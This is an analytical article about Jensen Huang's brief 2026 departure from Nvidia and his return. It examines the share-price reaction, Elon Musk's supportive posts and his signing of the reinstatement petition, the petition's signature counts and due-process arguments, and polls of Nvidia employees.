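The shares fell 4% when Huang left and rose 31% when he returned, a gap that his presence alone would not easily explain. Part of the explanation is that share prices respond to surprises. Suppose investors think a company is worth $180 a share with its chief executive and $140 without him, and they see an 80% chance that he is about to leave. The shares will trade at about $148, so his resignation will lower the price by only $8, not the full $40. The Wall Street Journal had reported the plan to remove Huang the day before he resigned, so many investors expected him to go. They had much less reason to expect his return, because the board had ruled it out.

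The rise on November 23 is therefore the better guide to what investors thought Huang was worth, but it overstates the effect of his return. Investors also learned from the same announcement that the US government saw no security risk in his return, which made a damaging fight between Nvidia and the administration less likely. The whole market rose that day too, with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gaining 4.3%. The computing companies IREN and CoreWeave and the computer maker Dell each gained more than 20%. Some of that was surely a response to Huang, since these companies' fortunes are closely tied to Nvidia's, but it is impossible to say how much.

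The falls had other causes too. *Nvidia Just Lost Nearly Half Its Value* (Phillips, 2026) dates the slide from October 6, more than three weeks before the first report about a spy. The Jerusalem Post counted a 32% fall over 24 trading days. Only the last two of those days came after the apology, so Nvidia had already lost about a quarter of its value before Huang apologized. Technology shares were falling generally after the midterm elections, and on the day Huang resigned traders saw a 91% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December.

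Other events also occurred during the eleven days Huang was away. On November 16, Nvidia and other AI companies led widespread losses, according to Newsday's *Wall Street shakes again* (2026). Nvidia published its quarterly results on November 17, and a US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19. The results were excellent, with revenue double that of a year earlier, but they covered a period when Huang was still in charge, so they don't show how Nvidia would do without him. The S&P 500 fell by about 8% from its closing level on November 12 to the eve of his return. Nvidia makes up about 5% of the index, so its fall directly accounts for only one or two of those eight percentage points.

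Even with all these causes mixed together, the share price shows fairly clearly that investors expected Nvidia to do better with Huang than without him, though not that they were right. A share price is a collective guess about future profits, and partly about what other investors will do. When famous investors and customers repeatedly say that a company cannot manage without its chief executive, shareholders may sell on his departure simply because they expect everyone else to. The price can also change quickly while the chief executive's ability stays the same. ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that the shares were down another 7% on the morning of November 25. By then, about half of the rally had gone.

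These figures support Maguire's claim about America even less. On the day Huang resigned, Nvidia's American rivals Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%. Xinhua attributed the gains to investors looking for companies that would benefit from the turmoil. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told the agency that if Nvidia's chips stopped being the best, people would switch to AMD's or Google's.

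## "That would be an honor": the reply about hiring Huang

On the evening of Wednesday, November 11, the financial blog ZeroHedge posted "Elon please hire Jensen" on X, and Musk replied, "That would be an honor." Judging by the ID numbers of the two posts, ZeroHedge posted at about 6:22 p.m. New York time and Musk answered almost exactly two hours later. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Nvidia's board was preparing to remove Huang. The directors were meeting to consider a future without him, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk says it would be an honor to hire Nvidia's Jensen* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Huang was still chief executive when Musk replied, and Nvidia announced his resignation the next morning.

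Musk had already taken Huang's side three days earlier. International Business Times' *Will Jensen Huang Join Elon Musk?* (2026) reported that he answered "I agree" to Maguire's post about Huang being irreplaceable. By the time of the "honor" reply, the report about Huang and one of his direct reports had also come out, which gave Musk a new reason to keep quiet, but he replied anyway.

### A compliment that became a job offer

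Musk did not name a job, say which of his companies might employ Huang, or say whether the two had discussed it. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Hiring NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Would Be an Honor* (2026) pointed out most of these gaps on the day of the resignation, and International Business Times noted that two other outlets, Teslarati and Investing.com, had also declined to call the reply an offer. Musk was responding to someone else's suggestion of a hire that could happen only if Huang left Nvidia. People often say that working with someone would be an honor when they mean only that they admire the person.

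Other outlets made Musk's reply sound much firmer. *Elon Musk Offers Job to Nvidia CEO Jensen With 'Honor'* (Kumar, 2026) appeared on the Indian site Gulte about half an hour after the reply. The next day, the Turkish news site Son Dakika went further with *İstifa eden Nvidia CEO'suna ilk iş teklifi Elon Musk'tan* (2026), which means roughly "First job offer to the Nvidia CEO who resigned comes from Elon Musk". The word "first" implies that more offers were on the way, but the summary under the headline quoted only the request to hire Huang and Musk's reply.

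Some articles contradicted their own headlines. Bored Panda's *Elon Musk Makes Unbelievable Offer After Report Reveals Cheating Nvidia CEO's Grim* explained in the text that the exchange was not a formal employment offer. Landymore's headline that Musk "Says He'll Hire Him" turns a compliment into a promise. Lin first wrote that Musk had said he wanted to hire Huang, then noted further down that the reply specified no job or company.

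SpaceX shares were up 3% to 4% on the morning of the resignation, and International Business Times cited Investing.com's view that investors were weighing an alliance between Musk and Huang. EconoTimes found that the shares had peaked about 5.5% above the previous day's close of $139.75, but cautioned that the trading data did not establish a cause. Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk Says It 'Would Be an Honor' to Hire Jensen Huang*, thought that some people were moving their money to the next safest big company in AI. His explanation is more convincing, because shares in AMD and Broadcom also rose that day, and neither company had any part in the talk about Musk.

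Musk may also have been writing for Nvidia's directors, who were deciding that night whether to part with Huang. A public reminder that the world's richest man would gladly hire him made dismissal look like a bigger loss. This is only a guess, but it fits the timing and would explain why Musk praised Huang as a possible employee rather than just wishing him well.

### The jobs other people proposed

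Musk had not named a job, so other people suggested some. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says it 'would be an honor' to hire ousted Nvidia* listed three possible projects: Terafab, the GPUs that SpaceX plans to manufacture, and Tesla's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI work). Musk's fans had pitched Huang as the head of Terafab, according to BriefTea's *Musk Says Hiring Ex-Nvidia Boss Jensen Huang Would Be An Honour*, a short summary of a CNBC report.

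*Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) covered Musk's announcement in March of Terafab, the chip plant planned by Tesla and SpaceX. He had floated the idea earlier at a Tesla shareholder meeting, where he compared it to the largest plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, "but way bigger". Each of those plants starts work on more than 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, every month. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that Huang had warned that such a plant would be extremely hard to build and that Musk might be underestimating the challenge. So fans were proposing Huang for a project he had publicly doubted.

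Huang's experience is also a poor match for Terafab. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so he has never run a leading chip factory. Alex (2026) made this objection in the opinion piece *Elon Musk Should Recruit Jensen Huang to Help Run Tesla's AI Future*. Terafab needs managers who have dealt directly with lithography (printing circuits onto silicon with light), materials and factory yields. Huang could recruit such people, but his own strength is in combining chips, software and networks into one system. Alex therefore argued for giving him a bigger job, running all of Tesla's work on AI, robotics and computing. Huang could then decide which processors Tesla should make for itself and which it should keep buying. He could also ask hard questions about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, such as what it can do reliably, what each unit costs and how often it breaks down.

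SpaceX's GPU plan was even less settled. In its stock market listing documents, the company told investors it expected to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from suppliers and might not achieve its aims for Terafab on time, or at all. According to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026), it was unclear whether SpaceX meant GPUs in the strict sense or AI processors in general. Tesla's accelerators are the closest of the three projects to the work Huang has done throughout his career, since the main task is designing a chip and the software around it.

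All these proposals were about what Musk would gain, and it is harder to see what Huang would have gained. Dellinger thought Huang would probably not go to SpaceX, because he was still worth about $150 billion, did not need to work, and probably owed his family some time at home. In *Jensen Huang is Available. Still Interested, Elon?*, a humorous column for Open Magazine, Singh imagined Musk explaining to Huang, who had run Nvidia for 33 years, why he might enjoy having a boss again. Huang's first task in the column is to go through the chip bill with a red pen and find things that Musk can stop buying from Nvidia.

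The joke has a serious point. Huang left Nvidia with a 3.6% stake in the company, according to Lin. If he helped Musk's companies make their own chips, they might buy fewer from Nvidia, so success in the new job would have hurt his own fortune. He would also have been competing with the company he had spent his career building. His allies were trying to get him back into it, so if he hoped to return, he had good reason to stay available.

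Nobody seems to have reported any talks between the two men about a job. International Business Times found no indication of them on the day of the resignation, and Singh noted that no offer had become public. They could have talked privately, but Huang returned to Nvidia after only eleven days, which made the question moot.

### Friendship

The simplest explanation for the reply is that Musk likes Huang. They have known each other for at least a decade, and both went to China with President Trump earlier in 2026, Business Standard reported. In May, an X user posted photos of them taken ten years apart and wrote that true friends are the most important thing in life. Musk reposted it with the word "True." In mid-October, two weeks before the first report about a Chinese spy, he wrote, "Old friends are the best friends. Jensen rocks." Lin collected both posts.

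Musk wrote these posts before the scandal, so they are good evidence that he did not invent the friendship in November to justify defending Huang. But they were public posts about one of the most powerful suppliers in the world. The October tribute also publicized a joint project, since it accompanied a clip of Huang discussing how their companies were working together on computers in space.

Huang has also praised Musk. In January 2025, at the CES technology show, he told Bloomberg TV that Musk was "working on exactly the right things". He was referring to the AI models of Musk's company xAI, Tesla's self-driving cars and the Optimus robot, which he called the three most important areas of AI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang praises Elon Musk for his AI progress* (Dyos, 2025) also reported Huang's view that Tesla's factories and large fleet of cars gave Musk a great advantage in collecting real-world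 data. Later that year, Huang called Musk "the ultimate GPU", comparing his ability to handle complex information to Nvidia's chips.

Huang's praise was high, but he had good reason to flatter Musk, whose companies buy a great many Nvidia chips, as a news story reposted as ljdevice's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Elon Musk the 'ultimate GPU'* pointed out. Colossus II, one of xAI's supercomputers, had at least 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time, with plans to expand to at least a million. Huang's remarks show that the two men were on good terms, but they are much weaker evidence that the two would have been friends without their business ties.

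Musk and Huang can have business reasons for their friendship and still be sincere. Business friends often become real friends, and a supplier who keeps his promises over ten years gives a customer good reason to like him. It would be hard for either man to separate the friendship from the business. In November 2025, they appeared together at a US-Saudi investment forum and announced supercomputing projects, according to MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025), a page from Saudi Arabia's communications ministry.

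### Musk's need for chips

Musk's companies depend heavily on Nvidia. Tesla uses Nvidia GPUs to train AI models for self-driving cars and robots. Nvidia also supplies computing technology for the cars' driver-assistance systems, although Tesla is developing its own chips. Singh noted that the original Colossus supercomputer in Memphis ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The best-known story about this dependence comes from Oracle's Larry Ellison. In September 2024 he described a dinner with Musk and Huang at Nobu, a sushi restaurant in Palo Alto, as "me and Elon begging Jensen for GPUs". He said they pleaded with Huang to take their money, and then to take more of it. Ellison was telling the story for laughs, so he may not have recounted the conversation exactly. But AI companies did want more GPUs than Nvidia could supply, which made Huang's goodwill valuable even to billionaires.

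The shortage had not ended by 2026. In its listing papers, SpaceX told investors that its plans for AI in orbit needed far more chips than it could get. Tom's Hardware reported that SpaceX had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. A company without a long-term contract has less protection if a supplier raises prices or serves other customers first, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with the person who runs the supplier.

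Musk's March post about continuing to buy Nvidia chips fits this explanation too. In it he called himself "a huge admirer of Nvidia and Jensen" and wrote that Nvidia's market value was well deserved. The post reads like a friendly note from a large customer who wants to keep buying.

Nvidia also has a financial stake in Musk's companies. It invested $10 billion in xAI in January 2026, as part of a $20 billion funding round. SpaceX bought xAI the next month and paid in shares, which gave Nvidia a stake in SpaceX. TechSpot explained these steps after some reports had described the stake as a new investment. Nvidia held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares at the end of June, worth nearly $21 billion, according to Fortune (2026). At SpaceX's closing price on the day of Musk's reply, they were worth about $17 billion.

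This stake gives Nvidia a reason to want Musk to succeed, but it gives Musk less reason to care how Nvidia does, since SpaceX's value does not depend directly on Nvidia's share price. If Nvidia were in trouble, it might sell its SpaceX shares, which could lower their price, but Nvidia was extremely profitable and had no obvious need for the cash.

A bigger problem with the commercial explanation is that, on the evening of November 11, Huang was about to lose his power over who got Nvidia's chips. A customer who cared only about supply would have kept quiet, or said something kind about the directors and whoever they chose next. Musk instead praised the man they were about to push out. He also had some reason to welcome trouble at Nvidia, because a weaker Nvidia might charge less and his companies were trying to make chips of their own.

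Musk could still have had a subtler commercial motive. He gave up nothing by replying, and if Huang kept his job or later got it back, he would remember Musk's support. Musk might also have believed what he later said in public, that some critical deals depended on Huang personally, in which case Musk's companies stood to lose if Huang left. And if Huang had wanted a new job, Musk would have had the first chance to hire him.

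Huang wanted looser limits on chip sales to China, while Musk had reportedly sided with the China hawks in the Trump administration, who wanted new restrictions on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips there. Agreement about China therefore doesn't explain why Musk defended Huang. Dellinger, who cited Axios for Musk's position, found it odd that he would then embrace Huang. It is less odd if Musk was being loyal to a friend whose politics he didn't share. Musk's position also fits the commercial explanation, since chips that don't go to China are available to American buyers such as SpaceX.

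### Musk's own history

Two writers suggested, less flatteringly, that Huang's behaviour did not bother Musk because of Musk's own past. Landymore wrote that Musk probably found the affairs easy to overlook, given what Landymore called Musk's own record of dubious relationships. Dellinger argued that Musk was showing solidarity with people who think great wealth should excuse bad conduct, and that this view appealed to him because he had escaped serious consequences himself.

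Part of their case rests on allegations that Musk denies. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had an affair with Nicole Shanahan while she was married to his friend Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, and that it led to the couple's divorce. Musk called the report false. He wrote on Twitter, now X, that he and Brin were friends, that he had seen Shanahan only twice in three years, both times with other people around, and that nothing romantic had happened. Shanahan also denied an affair.

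Also in 2022, Business Insider reported an allegation that Musk had exposed himself to a SpaceX flight attendant and propositioned her, and that SpaceX had paid her $250,000. Musk called the accusations "utterly untrue". Some SpaceX employees then circulated a letter calling on the company to condemn his behaviour. SpaceX fired eight of them, who later sued for sexual harassment and retaliation. The day before Musk replied to ZeroHedge, a federal appeals court ruled that they could pursue the case in court instead of private arbitration. The ruling did not decide whether their claims were true.

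Landymore also mentioned Shivon Zilis, the mother of several of Musk's children, and described her as a board member at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Musk has publicly acknowledged the children. Her case is the closest parallel to the reports about Huang and Nvidia employees because it involves someone senior at one of Musk's own companies, though it differs in that Huang was married and has admitted breaking his company's code of conduct.

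The argument from shared experience is plausible but has little direct evidence. Musk's reply did not mention the affairs, so the writers inferred his opinion of them from what they believed about his life. Many others also defended Huang, including Sweeney and Ackman, and neither writer suggested that those two had similar histories. If they could look past the affairs without such a history, Musk could have done so for reasons unrelated to his own.

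Their shared experience of being in the headlines may matter more. Musk has faced years of hostile coverage of his private life, some of which he says is false. He could feel for a friend in the same position whether or not the stories about either of them were true. This explanation is just as hard to check.

### How to tell the motives apart

Musk praised Huang in March, May and October 2026, before the public knew about any affair, so a shared history of scandal can't explain why he was friendly to Huang in the first place. At most it explains why the scandal didn't put him off, and ordinary loyalty would explain that equally well.

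Musk's behaviour after the resignation also counts in favour of friendship and against a narrow commercial motive. During the eleven days of Huang's absence, Colette Kress ran Nvidia, and Musk's companies still needed its chips. Musk kept defending Huang anyway, at some risk of annoying the people who now controlled the supply. This isn't decisive, because Huang's allies were already working for his return, and a shrewd customer might have bet on their success. The risk was also probably small, since Nvidia had strong reason to keep selling to such a large customer.

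Musk's one reply about Huang, who is both a friend and a supplier, could reflect loyalty, business or Musk's own past, so comparisons with other cases would be more useful. If Musk stood by a friend in similar trouble who had nothing to sell him, that would point to loyalty. If he was equally warm about the heads of other chip companies whom he hardly knew, that would point to business. If his own past was the reason, he should be lenient about affairs in general, including those of rivals and people he dislikes.

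Messages between the two men would show whether Musk contacted Huang out of public view, and whether they discussed a job, chips or how Huang was coping. Nvidia's order books would show whether Musk's companies received chips sooner, or on better terms, after Huang came back. But better treatment would not prove that Musk had been trying to get it, because a grateful friend might offer it without being asked.

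## The petition to reinstate Huang, which Musk signed

On Friday, November 13, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Musk wrote on X, "A petition is underway to reinstate Jensen and I'm signing it too." The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reproduced the post. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) dated the post to Saturday, but the post's ID number corresponds to about 3:50 p.m. on Friday in New York, when it was already Saturday in India.

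Until then, Musk had only praised Huang and said it would be an honor to hire him. Now he was asking the directors of a company that supplies his own to reverse a decision they had just made. The post also makes it less likely that he seriously hoped to hire Huang, since he could hardly have hired him if the petition succeeded.

Musk did not say which petition he meant. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* called this unclear, and EconoTimes' *Campaign Calls for Jensen Huang’s Return as Nvidia CEO After Resignation* (2026) noted that he had only said he planned to sign. He almost certainly meant Stand With Jensen, an open letter to Nvidia's board. People began sharing it on social media that Friday, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report, and Musk's name appeared on its list of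 signers. Anyone could have typed his name into the form, but the listing is fairly convincing when combined with his post.

His post did not mention due process or an investigation, the letter's two main themes. The next morning he gave a business reason for wanting Huang back. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) quotes him as writing that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". In the same post, he predicted that Nvidia would lose some critical deals.

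### The letter and the people behind it

The campaign's website describes it as an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and says that neither Nvidia nor Huang endorsed it. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that the organisers did not give their names. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these groups started the campaign. Huang's allies had a separate "war room" with the same aim, and one of them told the Financial Times that Huang supported it, according to Stan's *Huang’s allies form a war room* (2026).

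The letter asked Nvidia's directors to:

- reinstate Huang while an independent investigation established the facts, unless they could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests
- disclose the investigation's scope, independence and expected timeline
- let Huang respond before they made a final decision
- explain their concerns in public, with the evidence behind them

The "unless" in the first request put the burden of proof on the board, since Huang would get his job back if the directors made no public case against him. The New Indian Express' *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026) described the required proof as "clear evidence", and EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) described it as "compelling evidence". Either would have been awkward for the board to publish, because evidence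 about a relationship with an employee is also that employee's private business.

The organisers wrote that they had seen no evidence that the woman worked for a foreign intelligence service, and that "suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership". They accepted that 33 years in charge did not put Huang above accountability, but argued that it "requires evidence, a fair hearing, and a reasoned decision".

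Sweeney and Kalanick, who had already spoken up for Huang, were on the list. TechRadar's *'Stand with Jensen' petition calling for return of Huang as Nvidia's CEO* also named Tobias Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, and YouTube co-founder Steve Chen. The Express Tribune added Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator.

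MIT Technology Review noticed that the signers included many senior people from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. They have an interest in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Huang was their political ally because he had become a leading defender of such models to policymakers, some of whom worry that open models lack guardrails and that the most popular ones are Chinese. His supporters argue that everyone else will be worse off if a few powerful companies control AI. Many of them are also investors who profit when startups can build on cheap models.

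"Everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen," the ally told the Financial Times. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Musk is not quite outside that group, because xAI is trying to build such models.

Gerstner and Baker sent Nvidia's board a separate letter on the same Friday that was more cautious than the petition. They asked the directors to avoid "a rush to replace Jensen" and to keep "all options on the table", including his return. A shareholder could support this request and still think the board had been right to part with him.

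### How the count grew and what it can show

Fathima Zahra H reported the earliest known count, more than 43,000 signatures, in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*. That count must date from Friday or early Saturday, because the New York Times put the total just short of 100,000 on Saturday morning. By that afternoon, TechCrunch put it above 115,000. Inquisitr relayed both figures.

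The New Indian Express recorded 133,326 signatures early on Sunday, India time, and The Express Tribune reported more than 130,000 later that day. By Sunday evening the total had passed 150,000, according to Evertiq and *Jensen Huang weighs Nvidia CEO comeback as ally plans ‘war room’* (Chu, 2026).

On Monday, November 16, published signature counts were more than 170,000 in CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, more than 178,000 in Reuters, and more than 179,000 in Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026). Lilly's count, from a week before Huang's return, is the last known.

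The petition collected nearly 100,000 names in about a day and roughly 80,000 more over the next two days. Musk probably helped, since many headlines put his name first and at least three-quarters of the known total came after he signed (the count of 43,000 already included him). But other famous people were promoting the petition too, and the resignation was one of the biggest business stories of the year, so it is impossible to say how many people signed because of him.

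The New Indian Express also reported that 72,265 of the 133,326 signers had registered as shareholders, 7,918 as current or former Nvidia employees and 53,143 as other supporters. These numbers add up to the total, so the petition site evidently put each signer in a single category. Signers chose their own category, and the site states that nobody verified their affiliations or job titles. Inquisitr added that nobody had independently verified the total either.

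The petition's open online count can't show how many real people signed, because one person can sign under several names and someone with a simple program can add thousands. Even if every name was genuine, the count wouldn't measure opinion among Nvidia's shareholders or in the technology industry, because the signers were volunteers rather than a random sample and people who agreed with the board had no comparable list to join.

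The shareholder figure is especially hard to interpret because nobody knows how many shares the signers owned. The petition counted a person with one share the same as a fund with millions, while votes at a company depend on the number of shares. The petition also had no legal force. Stan noted that Nvidia's shareholders can ask for a special meeting only if they have held at least 15% of the shares for at least a year. Huang's own 3.6% stake would have supplied about a quarter of that 15%.

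Still, the count shows that the campaign reached well beyond Huang's billionaire friends. Even if half the names were fake or duplicates, about 90,000 people would have signed within four days.

### The due-process argument

"Due process" is a legal term for the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. That requirement doesn't apply to Nvidia's board, and American companies can generally dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. But the petition's supporters didn't need to show that the board had broken the law, because directors can act legally and still treat someone unfairly or make an expensive mistake by relying on newspaper reports.

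CBS News quoted the organisers as complaining that Huang might have been forced out "without even a few days to make his case". The dates partly support this complaint. According to a company filing, the board accepted his resignation on November 11, three days after his apology but on the same day as the first report about one of his direct subordinates. If that report was the deciding factor, he had a few hours to respond to it publicly.

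The directors had also planned at first to let Huang run the company during the investigation, so the petition's supporters were asking the board to go back to its own plan. But the board made that plan before the report about the employee, which gave the directors a reason to change it.

*Fuck This Bullshit*, an anonymous parody letter, answered that due process means an investigation followed by a decision, and that bringing Huang back first put the steps "in the wrong order". The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the board, which had let Huang go before its lawyers had established anything.

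Putting Huang on leave until the investigation ended would have addressed both complaints. It would also have protected the investigation better than the petition's proposal, because a chief executive who returns halfway through has power over many witnesses' careers.

The parodists also pointed out that Huang had already admitted an affair in writing, so nobody needed an investigation to establish that much. But he had not admitted to an affair with a suspected spy or with anyone at Nvidia, and an affair outside the company is much less obviously a reason to dismiss someone.

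The reports about Nvidia employees were a bigger problem for the campaign. Even one of the people lobbying for Huang's return told the Financial Times that "having an affair with a subordinate is a fireable offense", so the argument depends on whether the reports were true. Huang had not confirmed them when the petition began, so his supporters could reasonably ask the board to find out first. But the directors could have asked him, and they may have known more than the public did. Huang later admitted that he had broken the code of conduct, which makes it harder to argue that the board had only suspicions.

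Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised another objection, unrelated to Huang's private life. On November 15 he asked on Fox News whether Nvidia had used shell companies to sell chips to China, and pointed to a surge in its sales through companies registered in Singapore. He argued that if a bank had failed to comply with the rules in this way, "a lot of the executives would be removed". He wanted answers from the board within 10 days.

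Bessent's comparison assumed that Nvidia had broken the rules, yet only an investigation could answer his own questions about how high up any failure went and who had known. To that extent, he helped the petition's case. But he also gave the directors a reason to be cautious about reinstating Huang, one that the letter's line about "suspicion or association" did not address.

The parodists wrote that some of the best-known signers run companies that buy Nvidia's chips "by the truckload", which plainly applies to Musk. The letter argued for due process, while Musk argued that Nvidia would lose the deals that depended on Huang if it dismissed him. These arguments could lead to opposite conclusions. If the investigation had found serious misconduct, the board could have justifiably dismissed Huang by the letter's reasoning, but by Musk's, Nvidia would still have had a strong reason to keep him.

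### Whether the petition changed the board's mind

By November 16, the petition had grown very fast for three days, and Al Jazeera put the number of signatures at 177,000. This apparently had not swayed the directors. Reuters reported that day, citing three unnamed people, that the board was not considering Huang's return. "There is no comeback here," wrote Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor who studies chief executives.

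The directors reversed themselves a week later, and most of the known reasons were private. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of the resignation, and that one of them arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and the vice president. The administration also worked to reassure the board about national security and possible criminal charges, which a petition could not have done. Trump said the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the directors easier to persuade.

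The petition may have had an indirect influence. On the day of the Reuters report, Trump told reporters that people were asking Huang to return, and added, "That certainly isn't a bad idea." He could have been thinking of the petition, which was widely reported, or of the allies who were seeking his support. The long list of names may also have made an otherwise embarrassing reversal easier for the directors, since they could expect many shareholders to welcome it.

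Huang came back before the investigation had finished, which was close to what the letter had asked for. But the war room wanted the same thing and had access to the White House, so the result would probably have been much the same even if the petition had made no difference.

Reuters compared the campaign to events at OpenAI, which reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 after employees and investors opposed his removal. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the directors risked losing almost the entire staff. About 95% of the signatories in the New Indian Express' breakdown did not claim to be current Nvidia employees, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to quitting, so Nvidia's directors could have ignored it at much less risk.

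The directors themselves could say whether the petition came up in their meetings. If senators subpoena them, as Ricketts has urged, someone could ask.

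## Musk's posts after Huang returned, and what Nvidia employees wanted

Musk posted about Huang's return at least four times on Monday, November 23. His first post, "It is done", came shortly after the board's announcement, according to BriefTea's *Elon Musk Says 'The Mistake Has Been Corrected'*. He then replied to Nvidia's announcement with "The mistake has been corrected", at about 9:41 a.m. in New York, judging by the post's ID number. This is almost certainly the reaction that Casiano (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Elon Musk issues 5-word reaction to Jensen Huang's reinstatement*. Musk thought the directors had been wrong from the start, but they had never called Huang's departure a mistake and explained his return by what they had learned since.

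At about 12:54 p.m. Musk replied to someone who had praised him for standing by Huang. He wrote that everyone is your friend "when the chips are up", but your real friends are the people who support you when the chips are down. He added, "Fair-weather friends are worthless." The usual expression is only "when the chips are down", so "chips are up" was probably a pun on Nvidia's product.

The News International's *Elon Musk's Jensen Huang support comes with blunt message for 'fair-weather friends'* (2026) interpreted this as criticism of people who had not backed Huang as publicly as Musk had, but Musk named nobody. He could have meant Nvidia's directors, two of whom had served with Huang since 1993 and still parted with him. He could also have meant people who supported Huang only in public or only in private, since he had told the DealBook audience that he said the same thing in both. But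 he was replying to a compliment and may simply have been agreeing that he was a good friend.

Musk then posted at about 2:07 p.m., "Everyone I know at Nvidia wanted Jensen back and it shows." Kanchwala's *'The Mistake Has Been Corrected'* treats this post as separate from the five-word reply. Musk did not explain what "it shows" referred to. He may have meant the jump in the share price or Huang's welcome at the Santa Clara headquarters, where hundreds of employees filled several levels to applaud him and chant his name. This is Musk's last known comment on the scandal, although he posts so often that he may well have said more since.

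Musk's claim was only about people he knows, and it could easily be true. A customer of his size mostly deals with executives, salespeople and senior engineers. These people knew that he was Huang's friend and had signed the petition, so anyone who disagreed had little reason to tell him. Judging what the rest of the workforce wanted requires other evidence.

### The employees who signed the petition

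Evertiq reported that, by the campaign's own count, more than 7,500 current Nvidia employees had signed Stand With Jensen by November 15. CBS News put the number at almost 9,000 the next day. On November 20, Hindustan Times gave the figure as 10,000 in *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 'employees' seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026), sensibly putting "employees" in quotation marks.

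The share of Nvidia's workforce that signed is hard to calculate because the available headcounts are old. The human resources news site People Matters reported a workforce of about 30,000, of which 9,000 signers would be 30%. Nvidia has grown since then, and Huang told employees in late 2025 that the company had hired "several thousand" people in the previous quarter alone, according to Technology Magazine's *Why Does Nvidia's CEO Want 'Every Task' to be AI Automated?*. If Nvidia now has 40,000 employees, 9,000 signers would be 22.5% of the staff, and the later count of 10,000 would be 25%.

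Even a fifth of a company's staff is a lot for a petition only a few days old. But the true number of employees who signed may be lower, because nobody verified that the signers worked at Nvidia, and a fan of Huang's or a shareholder could have posed as an employee to make the letter more persuasive.

Some of the employees who did not sign surely wanted Huang back but dislike petitions, did not want their names on a public campaign against their own board, or never saw the petition. The count is therefore evidence that thousands of employees probably wanted him back, but it is little evidence of what the other 70% or more wanted.

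### The polls

The 88% figure comes from a survey on Blind, an app where, according to The Information, millions of workers gossip anonymously about their employers. *88% of Nvidia employees want Jensen Huang to stay* (Mark, 2026) reported the results on the evening of November 11. Of 232 employees, 88% (about 204) wanted Huang to stay, 11% (about 26) wanted him to resign voluntarily and 1% (about 2) wanted the board to remove him.

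The sample is small, but the bigger problem is how respondents were selected. If Blind had picked 232 employees at random, the true figure would probably be within about four percentage points of 88%. But it is unclear how Blind recruited them, and polls on an app like this normally reach only people who use it and choose to answer. Employees with strong feelings about Huang, whether positive or negative, were more likely to respond. An app where people complain about work might also attract his critics, so the poll could be wrong in either direction.

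The survey's timing matters more. It came the day before Huang officially resigned, as the 11% had wanted, and probably before Mark added an update reporting that Huang had had a relationship with an executive he managed. If so, most respondents were thinking about an affair with a suspected spy from outside the company, and some might have answered differently had they known about the relationship with a colleague.

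A vote inside Nvidia produced an even higher number. Employees organised it on the company's internal network hours after the resignation, and more than 97% of those who took part wanted Huang to stay. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported this as an exclusive in *英伟达宣布黄仁勋辞任CEO，员工内网投票超97%希望其留任* (2026) (roughly, "Nvidia announces Huang's resignation as CEO; over 97% in staff vote want him to stay"). It is unclear how many people voted. The organisers apparently wanted to plead for his return, and a vote like that mostly attracts people who agree with its purpose, since employees who were content with the resignation had no need to vote.

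Before the resignation, a longtime engineer posted in Nvidia's internal "suggestion box", asking the board to share its findings with employees and formally ask them whether Huang should continue. Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes WIRED's report that the post attracted more than 1,600 comments, "several" of which asked the board to bring Huang back. Wan (2026) went further in *97%支持率，最怕黄仁勋离开的，为何是员工？* ("97% support: why are employees the most afraid of Huang leaving?"), writing that the overwhelming majority of the comments supported his return. That may be true, but WIRED, which had seen the correspondence, did not say so.

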